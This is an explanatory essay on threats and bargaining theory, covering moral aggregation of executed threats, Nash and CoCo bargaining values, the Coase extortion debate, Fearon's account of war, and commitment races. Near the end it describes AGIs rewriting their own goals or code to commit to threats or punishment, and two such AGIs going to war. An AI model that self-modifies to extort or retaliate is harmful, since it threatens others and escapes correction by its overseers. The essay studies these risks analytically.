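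The difference between the two methods' results is much larger at the scale of the universe. *No Easy Eutopia* supposes that civilisation has spread to all 10²² stars it can reach, and that a common-sense utopia around a single star is enough to get at least halfway to the upper bound. If goods and bads count symmetrically and separately, then one star system's worth of bads is enough to stop the future from being mostly great. If 1% of resources go to executed threats, the bads amount to 10²⁰ star systems' worth. On the separate method, the goods are then close to their upper limit and the bads are close to their lower one, so the total is about zero. The value stays close to 1 on the joint method, because the goods still exceed the bads by a vast amount.

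It also matters whether a view is bounded below, meaning that it sets a limit on how bad a world can be. The table sets out the cases in *Convergence and Compromise*, assuming that executed threats take up a small but meaningful share of resources.

| Kind of moral view | How goods and bads combine | Prospects with a small share of executed threats |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded above, bads not much heavier than goods | Jointly | A mostly great future seems likely |
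| Bounded above, bads much heavier than goods | Jointly | A mostly great future seems unlikely |
| Bounded above and below, with the lower limit at least as far from zero | Separately | Net value of zero at most |
| Bounded above, with no lower limit or a far more distant one | Separately | Probably worse than extinction |
| Unbounded above, bads not much heavier than goods | Not specified | Uncertain |
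| Unbounded above, bads much heavier than goods | Not specified | A mostly great future is unlikely |

Only unbounded views that weigh bads and goods about equally clearly survive threats, since a 1% share going to executed threats lowers value by 2 percentage points. Prospects on these views are still uncertain, because groups with linear values may have little to gain from trading with one another. If value-destroying threats could be prevented, Forethought expects that trade would lead to a mostly great future on all but the linear views.

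On a joint view with heavy bads, a small increase in executed threats can do nearly all the damage. Suppose w is 100 and the bound is low enough that one star system gets halfway to it. If executed threats take up 0.98% of resources, the goods still outweigh the bads by about 10²⁰ star systems' worth, and the future is close to the best possible. At 1%, the bads outweigh the goods by a similar amount, and the future is worse than extinction. Forethought calls such a jump "scale tipping" and counts it against joint aggregation.

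MacAskill and Moorhouse also find any meaningful lower bound implausible. Under separate aggregation, adding any amount of suffering to a world already close to the lower bound would hardly make it worse, so even a small benefit would justify it. That leaves separate aggregation without a lower bound, which *No Easy Eutopia* describes as "perhaps the least implausible" kind of bounded view. Executed threats do the most damage on this kind of view.

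In a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary of the companion essay, OscarD finds separate aggregation quite implausible, partly because it is hard to say whether to add up moments, lives or galaxies. He suggests multiplying average welfare by a function of population that levels off as the population grows. MacAskill replied that this avoids scale tipping and resembles a view the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed, but that it would probably make near-term extinction look very good. On OscarD's proposal, a few executed threats need not be a disaster. If they made 1% of lives as bad as the others are good, average welfare and the value of the future would both fall by 2%.

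Someone unsure which view is right must still decide how much to give up to prevent threats. Forethought gives an example with three equally likely views. On all three, the best feasible future is worth 1. The worst feasible future is worth −1 on two of them and −10,000 on the third, which is bounded above but not below. The simplest method, averaging these figures, puts the worst future at −3,334. About one chance in 3,300 of the worst future would then cancel out the value of an otherwise certain best future.

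But this method assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views, which MacAskill and Moorhouse consider implausible. They compare a cautious option with a bold one that brings a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. On the simple average, the bold option is far worse than extinction. Scaling the views so that each has about as much at stake in general makes the two options nearly equal, and comparing the views in pairs makes the bold option far better. Forethought still concludes that people should try hard to prevent value-destroying threats, even if this means giving up other benefits, because most of the views it considers are sensitive to them. How much people should give up depends on which method they use, and that choice remains unsettled.

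### How far to trust the argument

The argument shows what would follow if executed threats took up a given share of resources, but it does not estimate that share. Even 1% of 20 billion galaxies would be 200 million galaxies, and a threatener would normally rather have its target comply than spend even one galaxy on harm. Whether the share could be anywhere near 1% depends on how often targets refuse and why threateners then carry out their threats.

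The distribution of executed threats also matters. On a linear view, a certain loss of 1% of resources to threats is as bad as a 1% chance of losing all resources to them. On the symmetric separate view, the certain loss reduces the value of the future to about zero, while the 1% chance lowers the expected value by only about 2 percentage points, because there is a 99% chance of no bads. Frequent small executed threats would therefore be much worse on that view than a rare catastrophe that used the same resources on average.

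Measuring threats by the resources they use could also understate the harm they can do. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk raised the possibility of vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which a small region of space drops to a lower energy state and the change spreads outwards, destroying everything it reaches. Unless somebody were policing every region, an agent that controlled very little might be able to destroy everything by triggering this. Preparing the threat would use almost no resources. Carrying it out could reduce the value of the future to zero, though it could not make the future worse than extinction would.

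The assumption that harm takes few resources to produce is also unproven, and Forethought presents it only as a possibility. The companion essay argues that the very best experiences are far better than most others and the very worst are far worse, but this gives no reason to think that the worst take fewer resources to produce than the best. If they don't, a high w has to come from the moral view itself, and people who weigh suffering and happiness equally have much less to fear from a small share of executed threats.

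An estimate of the value that threats destroy should count only executed threats that produce something truly bad. A threatener aims at whatever the target hates, and the target may be wrong about what is bad. Destroying a temple, for example, could be a catastrophe to those who worship there but not matter on the correct moral view, whatever that is. The relevant share of executed threats may therefore be smaller than the total, but perhaps not much smaller, because people with very different views object to suffering, and a threatener could use it against many of them.

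A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether blackmail would still be a problem if there are objective moral truths, since more intelligent agents should become better at judging how far to trust their own moral views. Better moral judgment would help if knowing what is right were enough to make agents do it. But *Convergence and Compromise* treats it as a serious possibility that people might learn the correct moral view without being motivated to act on it. Alice, for example, could know that mistreating animals is wrong and still find it useful to threaten to do so.

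MacAskill and Moorhouse say that they have "not particularly dug into" threats, despite the subject's importance. They add that there is very little public writing on it, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely, which makes researchers reluctant to publish. They note that some decision theories may make agents more vulnerable to threats than others, but they leave this out of their analysis. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse explained that the essays said little about futures worse than extinction in order to keep the argument focused, and that he and MacAskill did not consider such futures very unlikely. MacAskill also says that he set aside risks of suffering on an astronomical scale when giving his estimate of 5–10%, which he calls "a big caveat". Executed threats could cause such suffering, so the estimate may leave out much of the damage they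 could do.

More participants mean more possible trades, but also more agents who might make threats. Forethought worries about concentrated power because a small ruling group is less likely to include anyone with the correct moral view. But in reply to a comment on the summary, Moorhouse pointed out that more actors could also increase the expected quantity of bads, perhaps as fast as the quantity of goods.

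One reader in the same discussion thread thinks humanity will probably miss a target as narrow as a near-best future, partly because of value-destroying threats, and would rather aim for steady improvement. The researcher Carl Shulman, commenting on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, draws a different lesson. If the future has to go right in a great many separate ways, fixing one of them still leaves it far from the best. He would therefore put more weight on worlds where things go right systematically, for instance through better bargaining, and on preventing a catastrophe that would spoil them. By that reasoning, preventing threats matters most in worlds where trade would otherwise succeed.

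## How the power to harm changes a bargain

A party that can make failed talks worse for the other side can get a larger share of a bargain, even when both sides expect to agree. In game theorists' best-known solution for two people who can pay each other, a threatener who never inflicts the harm can still gain half of what the target would lose from it, minus half of what the threatener would lose by inflicting it.

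### Nash's solution

Two parties who could both gain from a deal usually have many deals to choose from. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point.

In Tomasik's example, the ecologists and the welfarists each expect 50 from racing at even odds. The balanced deal gives each 60, so the product of their gains is 10 × 10, or 100. The clumsy deal gives them 52 and 55, so the product is 2 × 5, or 10. Nash's rule therefore selects the balanced deal.

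Multiplying is the only rule that meets all four of Nash's conditions. The parties should not settle for a deal if another would be better for both. If their positions are identical, they should get the same. The units each party uses to measure its own utility shouldn't matter, since different agents' utilities have no common scale. (Multiplying all the ecologists' figures by 100 multiplies every product by 100, so the same deal still has the highest product.) Finally, removing deals that the parties would not have chosen shouldn't change the outcome. This last condition is the most doubtful, because a party might offer to give up a very favourable option in return for a concession, even if neither side expects to choose it.

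In this version, circumstances determine the disagreement point, and neither side can change it. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extends the theory to cases where the sides can make threats. Each side first commits to a threat, which is what it will do if they reach no agreement. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and the sides then bargain as before. Because both can foresee how the bargaining will go, they choose their threats for the effect on the final deal. How much a side would like to carry out its threat matters only through that effect.

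### The CoCo value

The calculation is simplest when the parties can pay each other and each values every dollar equally. Let T be the largest total that Alice and Bob can produce together, and let a and b be what they would get if both carried out their threats. The product of their gains is largest when the gains are equal, so they split the surplus over the disagreement point evenly:

Alice's share = a + (T − a − b)/2 = T/2 + (a − b)/2

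Bob's share = b + (T − a − b)/2 = T/2 + (b − a)/2

Threats don't affect T, the total Alice and Bob can share if they agree, but they can change a and b, the amounts Alice and Bob would each get if the talks failed. Alice therefore wants a − b to be as large as possible, and Bob wants it to be as small as possible. Neither has a reason to care how badly they would both do if the talks failed. A threat that would cost each of them $10 leaves the bargain unchanged, while one that would cost Alice $10 and Bob $30 raises a − b by $20 and is worth half of that, $10, to her.

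Since whatever one side gains from its choice of threat the other loses, choosing threats is a zero-sum game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player game of this kind has a single value, which each side can secure on average by playing well, whatever the other does. Substituting that value into the formula gives the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value:

CoCo value = half the largest joint total + half the value of the zero-sum game in "my payoff minus yours".

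The name "CoCo value" comes from Kalai and Kalai's *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2013). They split any two-player game with payoffs A and B into two parts. In one, both players receive the average, (A + B)/2, so their interests coincide. In the other, one player receives (A − B)/2 and the other receives (B − A)/2, so their interests are opposed. The players cooperate fully in the first part, and the second part determines who pays whom. Nash, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten had each proposed a solution by a different route, and Kalai and Kalai show that these all agree with the CoCo value when two players know all the payoffs and can pay each other.

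### An option nobody uses

Suppose that Alice can do nothing except pay Bob, and Bob must choose X or Y. Later he acquires a third option, Z.

| Bob's choice | Alice gets | Bob gets | Total | Bob's payoff minus Alice's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Y | 60 | 20 | 80 | −40 |
| Z (added later) | −200 | 40 | −160 | 240 |

Bob would choose X on his own, but Y produces the larger total, 80. With only these two options, his best threat is also X, which puts him 41 ahead of Alice. The CoCo value is therefore 80/2 + 41/2, or 60.5, for Bob and 80/2 − 41/2, or 19.5, for Alice. They reach this division if Bob chooses Y and Alice transfers 40.5 to him. Each is then 19.5 better off than under X.

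Once Z is available, Bob's best threat puts him 240 ahead of Alice. His share rises to 160 (40 + 120), and Alice's falls to −80 (40 − 120). Bob still chooses Y, but Alice now pays him 140. She ends up 80 worse off than if Bob had ignored her and chosen X. The only change is that Bob now has Z, an option he never uses and that is slightly worse for him than X.

In the earlier example of Alice's button, the same formula gives her much more than the $1,000 she asked for. Pressing it would leave her with $9,500 and Bob with nothing. Half of their combined $20,000 plus half of $9,500 comes to $14,750, so the button is worth $4,750 to her.

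Under this rule, the power to harm does not always raise a player's payoff. Kalai and Kalai consider a player who can either leave both players with 2 or reduce the other's payoff to 0. If doing so would not lower her own payoff, the CoCo value gives her 3 and the other player 1. If it would lower her payoff by more than the other player's, each gets 2, because a threat brings no gain when carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. A rival rule, based on what each player can guarantee separately, still gives her 3 in that case, however much carrying out the threat would hurt her.

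### Bargains among many

With many agents, any group might side against any other. The economist John Harsanyi extended Nash's theory to this case in 1963. In the version for people who can pay one another, each possible coalition plays against everyone else as if each side were a single player. Each side tries to maximize its own total payoff minus the other's. The coalition's worth, v, is its CoCo value in that contest.

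The players then divide the overall total using the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Suppose they join a coalition one at a time in random order, and each receives the amount by which joining raises the coalition's worth. A player's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders. For player i in a group of n, it can be written as a sum over every coalition S that includes i, where s is the number of members in S:

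share of i = sum of [(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(everyone outside S)]

A player's share depends on how well each coalition containing that player would do in a hypothetical conflict with its opponents.

Suppose Bob has a weapon that can destroy $1,000 belonging to any one person. He can use it only once, at no cost to himself. Against a single possible target, it earns him $500. With two possible targets, it earns him the average of what he adds to the group by joining first, second or last. If he joins first, he adds $500, because he can threaten someone outside. If he joins second, he adds $1,000, because the person already there was under threat and is now on the side with the weapon. If he joins last, he adds $500 by freeing the other two from the threat. The average is about $667. With m possible targets, he earns $1,000 × m/(m + 1), so a weapon that could harm only one person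 earns him $990 from a crowd of 99, with each person paying $10. If he could use it on all 99, he would get $49,500.

Harsanyi's theory also covers parties that have no common currency, such as groups with different moral views. Near any point on the Pareto frontier, one party can gain a little only if another loses, and the ratio of the gain to the loss can serve as a local exchange rate. A solution is a point where, if the parties converted their utilities at that rate and calculated their shares, each would already have its share. When two parties face a fixed disagreement point, this gives Nash's original solution. With more parties there may be several such points, and the parties would have to bargain again over which to choose.

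By contrast, in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, Ray and Vohra (2024) treat what a coalition could threaten to do as a constraint on the final agreement. Nash subtracts the disagreement point from players' payoffs before measuring their gains, but Ray and Vohra don't subtract coalitional threats in this way. A coalition's alternative can therefore rule out some agreements without automatically shifting the choice among the rest in its favour.

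### The axiom that rewards harm

Kalai and Kalai prove that the CoCo value is the only rule for two players that satisfies six axioms. Most are hard to object to. For example, the players should achieve the largest possible total, and someone who starts with an extra $100 should finish with an extra $100. The trouble comes from monotonicity in actions, the axiom that having more options never hurts you.

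A simplified form of their proof shows how Bob gains from having Z under this axiom. It starts with a game in which Bob can only do Z, but Alice can press a button that changes the result to −80 for her and 160 for him. Whether or not she presses it, Bob finishes 240 ahead of her. The other axioms then require a settlement that also leaves him 240 ahead and achieves the largest total, which is 80, so Bob gets 160 and Alice gets −80.

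If Bob can also choose X or Y, he must still get at least 160, since extra options cannot hurt him. If Alice then loses her button, that cannot help her, and the largest total is still 80 because Bob can choose Y, so his share cannot fall. This is the original game with X, Y and Z, so Bob must get at least 160 in that game. A parallel argument shows that Alice must get at least −80.

In the post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor objects to the step that gives Bob his other options back. Alice might well pay a lot to someone who was stuck with Z through no fault of his own, but it doesn't follow that she should pay as much to someone who could choose X and would prefer it.

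Diffractor's counterexample to the axiom is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver's car never had a steering wheel, a sensible opponent will swerve. Adding a wheel lets the opponent demand that this driver sometimes swerve instead, so the extra option makes the driver worse off.

Kalai and Kalai defend the axiom with an example of what could go wrong without it. Two neighbours share a lawn that one of them should water. Whoever waters it gains 1 after the effort, and the other gains 5. The CoCo value gives each of them 3, with the idle neighbour paying 2 to the one who waters. Suppose one neighbour's sprinkler breaks. The other would rather water the lawn than let it die, so the neighbour with the broken sprinkler could refuse to pay and keep the full 5. If the rule allowed this, each neighbour would have a reason to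 break their own sprinkler first.

The axiom thus encourages people to acquire ways of hurting others, but dropping it can encourage them to disable themselves. The ROSE value drops the axiom and is designed as an alternative rule under which people gain nothing from merely being able to destroy another's utility.

### The cost of unused weapons

Diffractor points out that under the CoCo value, if you have an option that you don't care about but that someone else would pay $1,000 to avoid, you should get $500. This gives everyone an incentive to invent nastier ways to hurt their opponents, purely to influence negotiations.

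The resulting waste arises when the players prepare their threats, not when they divide the gains, because they always achieve the largest total available at that point. Z raises Bob's share by 99.5, so he would spend up to that much to develop it. If he spends 60 on Z, which neither of them will use, he is still 39.5 better off, but he and Alice together have only 20 instead of 80.

Suppose Alice can respond by spending 60 on a weapon of her own, which would lower Bob's payoff by 200 and hers by 1 if she used it. If both are armed and the talks fail, Alice gets −201 and Bob gets −160. Bob is 41 ahead, as he was before either had a weapon, so the CoCo value returns to 19.5 for Alice and 60.5 for Bob. Subtracting what each spent on weapons leaves Alice with −40.5 and Bob with 0.5. Each still does better by arming, whatever the other does. If they carried out their threats, a breakdown in the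 talks would also now be far worse than Bob choosing X.

Economists discussed a version of this problem when debating the Coase theorem. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining costs nothing, people will settle problems such as pollution efficiently, whoever has the law on their side. If a factory has the right to pollute, for instance, its neighbours can pay it to cut back. Medema (2014), in *The World(s) in the Model(s)*, traces the extortion objection to Stanislaw Wellisz, who suggested in 1964 that people might threaten to start harmful businesses just to be paid not to.

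A related objection applies even when nobody makes threats. David Bramhall and Edwin Mills argued in 1966 that paying polluters to cut back raises profits in their industry, which attracts more firms in the long run, while charging them for pollution drives firms out. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi had made a similar point in 1965 but withdrew it in 1968, reasoning that if bargaining could remove the inefficiency in the short run, it could also remove any that arose later.

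Calabresi's reply applies only partly to Bob's weapon. If Alice reaches Bob before he develops Z, they can agree that he won't and save the 60. But he would want at least the 39.5 he expects to gain from Z, so Alice would still have to pay. She would also have to find everyone else who might develop such a weapon, and paying them would give more people a reason to claim they were about to develop one. She could deal with all of them if bargaining cost nothing, but that assumption is hard to accept in a large population.

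The debate continued through the 1970s, with Daly and Giertz's *Externalities, Extortion, and Efficiency* in the *American Economic Review* in 1975, and a comment by Daniel Bromley and their reply in the same journal in 1978. According to Medema's *‘A magnificent business prospect . . .’* (2014), each author's conclusion about whether the theorem survived extortion depended on the assumptions in their model. The debate therefore did not settle how much people would waste on preparing threats.

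### Does the value describe real bargaining power?

A defender of the CoCo value can point out that it measures every kind of bargaining strength, and that most kinds have nothing to do with blackmail. In Kalai and Kalai's main example, two hot-dog sellers choose between a beach with 100 customers and an airport with 40. One makes $1 per hot dog and the other makes $2, and they split the customers if they go to the same place. Without a deal, both would go to the beach and make $50 and $100. They make the most in total if the less profitable seller takes the airport and makes $40, while the other makes $200 at the beach. Under the CoCo value, he then pays her $55, so she ends up with $95 and he ends up with $145. She can ask for this because she could have gone to the beach, and few people would object to that.

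The fallback in this example is what the sellers would do anyway. Likewise, X is what Bob would do if he could not demand anything from Alice. By Elhauge's test, announcing X is a warning, while announcing Z is a contrived threat. The CoCo value does not depend on this distinction, only on how far ahead each option would put Bob.

The argument for counting Z as well is that Bob might reject a rule that ignores it. If he could get 160 by making his own threats, he would have no reason to use an arbitrator who offered him 60.5. But this assumes that his threat would work. If Alice refused to pay, Bob would lose 1 by choosing Z instead of X. Nash's model avoids this difficulty by assuming that he has already bound himself to carry out the threat. Diffractor finds such a fallback suspicious, since Bob chose it only because he expected Alice to give in. A commenter on the post replies that an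 agent who can choose a policy in advance can sensibly choose one of carrying out such threats, because that policy wins the better deal. But Alice could just as well choose in advance never to pay, and then Bob's policy would gain him nothing.

Kalai and Kalai accept that commitments can conflict in this way. In a version of the lawn example where only one neighbour can water, she could leave her gardener irrevocable instructions to water only if the other neighbour pays her $4. He could instead walk away first, leaving her to water it without payment. They regard the equal split as a balance between these commitments. They also admit that it can look unfair if she owns the lawn and he only enjoys the view, because she would be charging him for watering her own grass.

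Nash's assumption that parties can bind themselves is easier to defend when they deal with each other repeatedly. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) extend his reasoning to two players who interact indefinitely and can sign contracts. They find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in this setting than in Nash's one-off negotiation. This supports using the CoCo value to describe long relationships more than single encounters between strangers.

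Kalai and Kalai recommend the value mainly to arbitrators, not as a description of how people bargain. They note that countries choosing between trade, aid and military action may have nobody to enforce their promises. Even with an arbitrator, the parties may disagree about who is stronger. For two professional wrestlers who would earn more by staging a good show than by fighting in earnest, Kalai and Kalai suggest a private practice bout, with the winner taking a larger share of the prize. That would be an easy way to compare strength at wrestling, but nobody can test a threat like Z without doing the harm. Successful bargains provide no evidence either, because nobody finds out what the parties would have done if the talks had failed.

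## Why threats get carried out

In Nash's theory of bargaining, threats affect how two sides divide the gains, but neither side carries them out, because each knows what the other would lose and they settle first. Alice and Bob would also both be better off settling than if she pressed the button, so if she presses it, something must have prevented a deal. How often this happens matters because, on some moral views, even a small share of executed threats could outweigh most of the good in the future.

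### The puzzle of costly fights

Political scientists face the same puzzle about war. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) imagines two states that have to divide $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each, and both would prefer any split that gives each more than that. Even a state that expects to gain from a war would do better to get the same result without fighting.

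Two sides may fight because they cannot divide what they both want. Fearon finds this explanation unconvincing, because states can usually add money or other concessions to a deal, or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a similar solution for two countries that want the same territory. If both trust the same war simulator, they can let it decide who gets the territory. Each country then has the same chance of winning as in a real war, without the losses of fighting one.

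Agreement can also fail because one side cannot trust the other to keep its word. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to help defend Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Bob faces the same problem if Alice keeps her button after he pays. He might gladly give her $1,000 for lasting safety, but she can demand more the next day.

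Fearon's remaining explanation is that one side knows something the other does not, and has a reason to hide it or lie about it.

### When only the target knows the harm

In this example with made-up figures, carrying out a threat would leave the target between 0 and 100 worse off, with every amount equally likely. The target knows the amount, but the threatener knows only the range. Carrying out the threat would also leave the threatener 10 worse off. She makes one non-negotiable demand, d, and can bind herself to carry out the threat if the target refuses.

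The target pays if the harm would cost him more than d, and otherwise refuses. He therefore pays with probability (100 − d)/100 and refuses with probability d/100. The threatener's average gain is

d × (100 − d)/100 − 10 × d/100 = (90d − d²)/100.

This is highest when 90 − 2d = 0, so her best demand is 45.

| Demand | Chance that the target pays | Chance that she executes the threat | Her average gain |
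|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 20% | 14 |
| 45 | 55% | 45% | 20.25 |
| 70 | 30% | 70% | 14 |
| 90 | 10% | 90% | 0 |

The threatener is acting rationally. Demanding 20 would let her carry out fewer threats, but what she collects from targets with a lot to lose exceeds what she loses by harming the others.

Whenever a threat is carried out, both sides still miss a deal they would have preferred. A target who would lose 30 would rather pay 20, and the threatener would rather receive 20 than spend 10 on carrying out the threat. Once he refuses to pay 45, she knows that he would lose less than that, so she has a reason to lower her demand. But if targets expected her to lower it, those with more to lose would also refuse at first and wait for a better offer. She can profitably demand 45 only because she has ruled out haggling.

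In Fearon's model of war, one state demands territory from another without knowing what war would cost the other state. If those costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 100, the first state's own cost is 10 and enough territory is at stake, the arithmetic is the same as in the illustration and war breaks out 45% of the time. Fearon proves that, for a broad class of distributions, there is some risk of war whenever the first state's costs are low enough. In the illustration, if carrying out the threat costs the threatener c, the best demand is (100 − c)/2. The chance that the threat is carried out then falls from 50% when c is 0 to zero when c is 100.

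The target cannot solve the problem by saying how much he would lose, because every target would claim to lose almost nothing. Fearon shows that in his model mere announcements like this do not change the demand or the risk of war, at least if the state making the demand does not choose it at random. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Mobilizing troops is more convincing, since a state unwilling to fight would hesitate to do it, but it can also make war more likely.

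A better negotiating procedure does not always help either. Clifton reports that Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay showed in 2011 that two states unsure of each other's strength can reliably settle peacefully only if war would cause large enough losses. The settlement must give each side at least what it would expect from fighting with the strongest army it might have, and the losses avoided must be large enough to make this possible for both.

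Fearon's evidence is better for hidden resolve than for hidden strength. If hidden strength were often the issue, leaders should become less confident of victory when an opponent stands firm, but he knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis. Leaders do very often revise their views of an opponent's willingness to fight. The illustration concerns something close to willingness, since the target hides how much he minds the harm.

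### Commitment races

In the illustration, only the threatener can bind herself. If the target can too, he may bind himself never to give in, and then each has a reason to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes how this can end badly. He considers agents who choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such agents will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and will themselves give in to credible threats unless they have too much reputation to lose.

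An agent of this kind adapts to whatever commitments it already knows about. In the game of Chicken, a driver who sees the other throw out their steering wheel will swerve. The winner is therefore whoever commits before learning of the other's commitment, which is not necessarily whoever acts first in time. If both drivers commit without knowing that the other has, they crash.

Clifton's agenda uses Chicken to model threats made this way. Both agents get 0 if neither commits. If only one commits, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both commit, each gets −10. Suppose each commits with probability q. Committing then yields (1 − q) − 10q on average, and holding back yields −q. These are equal when q is 10%, so in the equilibrium where both choose at random, both commit 1% of the time. But this assumes that both know the stakes and have worked out what to do, and a race gives them a reason to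 commit before they have done either.

In Kokotajlo's example, two artificial general intelligences think briefly about game theory and then, to prevent extortion, alter themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than Nash's bargaining solution would give. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which sets each side's gains in proportion to the most it could have gained. By the time they meet many years later, neither can change its standard of fairness, so each regards the other as a bully and they go to war.

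### Would sensible agents avoid the race?

Even capable agents may fail to foresee this problem and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo argues that an agent has to weigh the benefit of thinking longer against the risk that others will commit first. All of them would gain if everyone took more time, but each can gain by committing early, so they may make their most important commitments when they know least.

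Another objection is that an agent persuaded to commit in a hurry would fall for many other silly arguments for acting before it is too late, and so would be too incompetent to do much harm. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not count on it. The argument for haste is also stronger than the objection implies, because committing first does help against an opponent who will adapt.

Costly fights over threats are fairly rare among people today, but human history is a poor guide to how AGIs would behave. Kokotajlo points out that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, while an AGI could alter its own code. AGIs might also be harder to retaliate against and care less about their reputations. These differences don't show that such fights would be common, and Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is a big one. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game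 / decision theory*, expects smart agents mostly to avoid catastrophic conflict, but finds several popular arguments for this overconfident.

Agents could also make more careful commitments. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) explains that conditional commitments, which depend on what others do, are usually harder to construct than unconditional ones but can achieve more. In Clifton's example, two agents want the same prize. Each threatens to do harm only if the other rejects a particular split, rather than demanding the whole prize. Both prefer this to the race if the split gives each more than they expect from racing. But they have to name the same split, so the method fails if they use different bargaining solutions, as Kokotajlo's two AGIs do, or slightly different estimates of the payoffs. Clifton suggests they could instead commit to a procedure, such as taking turns to make offers.

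Agents might also make their commitments conditional on new information. Suppose Alice binds herself to press her button unless she learns that Bob had already bound himself to refuse. This prevents a collision, but Bob can now defeat her threat by binding himself first and letting her know. Likewise, if Bob drops his refusal whenever he learns that Alice has bound herself, it no longer protects him from her. Agents who drop their commitments whenever they learn of an opposing one avoid collisions, but they have little power to threaten or to resist threats.

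Agents may do better if their commitments let them give way after some discoveries but not others. One of Kokotajlo's AGIs could commit to give way if it learned that the other followed a different but reasonable standard of fairness, and to stay firm against an agent that had simply bound itself to demand more. That would have prevented their war. It would also encourage agents to adopt whichever reasonable standard favoured them most, but this might do little harm if reasonable standards do not differ much.

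A waiting period before commitments become binding would give agents time to discover a conflict and withdraw. But they might then race to confirm their commitments, and the rule would achieve nothing if they could bind themselves another way. Hasty commitments can also rule out later remedies. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, warns that AIs or the people overseeing them could mistakenly prevent changes to a game that would leave every party at least as well off.

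### Threats that targets do not believe

Many threats are never carried out, because the threatener would back down if the target refused. Game theorists explain this with the concept of a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan must still be the best choice at every later stage of the game. Alice's plan to press the button fails this test, because once Bob has refused, she would do better to walk away. The theory therefore predicts that rational agents who meet only once and cannot commit themselves in advance will not carry out threats.

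Reputation, commitment devices and temperament can all lead agents to carry out threats even when doing so leaves them worse off. Clifton cites experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People typically refuse unfair splits even though refusing costs them money, which amounts to carrying out a costly threat. AI systems that learn from people, or leave decisions to them, might do the same.

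Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an AGI could have reason to change its own goals in order to make threats or resist blackmail. This would work only if other agents could observe at least part of its new goals.

How often a committed threatener has to carry out her threat depends on what targets believe. Suppose the threatener in the illustration has bound herself, but the target thinks there is only a 50% chance that she has. He will pay 45 only if the harm would cost him more than 90, so she carries out her threat 90% of the time. If she knew about his doubts, her best demand would be 20, which he would pay if the harm would cost him more than 40. She would then carry out her threat 40% of the time. Threateners are therefore especially likely to carry out their threats when they overestimate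 how far others believe them.

Such doubts are hard to remove by talking. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann observes that threateners and targets both have a reason to look determined, whatever they plan to do. A threatener can show resolve by carrying out part of the threat, but this does some of the threatened harm. If she could carry out the threat only long after the dispute had ended, she might have no good way to show that she would.

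### Agents who want to do harm

Some agents would not need to force themselves to carry out a threat, because they would enjoy it or regard it as deserved punishment. Suppose the threatener in the illustration gained 20 from carrying out the threat instead of losing 10. Her best demand would rise to 60, and she would carry out the threat 60% of the time. Even if she knew exactly how much the target would lose, they could not make a deal when his loss would be less than 20, because she would want more than he was willing to pay.

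In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton defines costly conflict as an outcome that is worse for all the agents involved than some other outcome. If a threatener wants to do harm more than the target wants to prevent it, that harm does not fit this definition, however bad it is for everyone else. Better information would not stop it, since no bargain between the two would make both better off. Elhauge's test would count a proposal from such a threatener as a warning, unless the threatener had acquired the desire to do harm in order to win concessions, as an AGI might by rewriting its goals.

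### Retaliation, reputation and crowds

Targets can discourage threats by making them costlier to carry out. In one of Baumann's examples, Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500. She then has less reason to threaten him if she believes he will retaliate, but if she doesn't believe it and carries out her threat, the two buttons together destroy $13,500 instead of $10,500.

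A target known for refusing will receive fewer threats, but once somebody has made one, concern for reputation gives both sides more reason to hold out. Baumann considers terrorists who capture an American journalist and demand $1 million. The US government might value her life at much more than that and still refuse, because paying would invite other groups to take hostages. According to Baumann, all the major Western powers signed a commitment not to pay such ransoms, but only the United States and Britain keep to it. Kidnappers who have seen other governments pay may overestimate their chances of getting a ransom.

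Settling can be harder when several threateners make demands of one target, because the target may be unable to satisfy them all and some may carry out their threats. Baumann tentatively doubts that such "threat auctions" would work well, since refusing everyone becomes more attractive as the total the target would have to concede grows.

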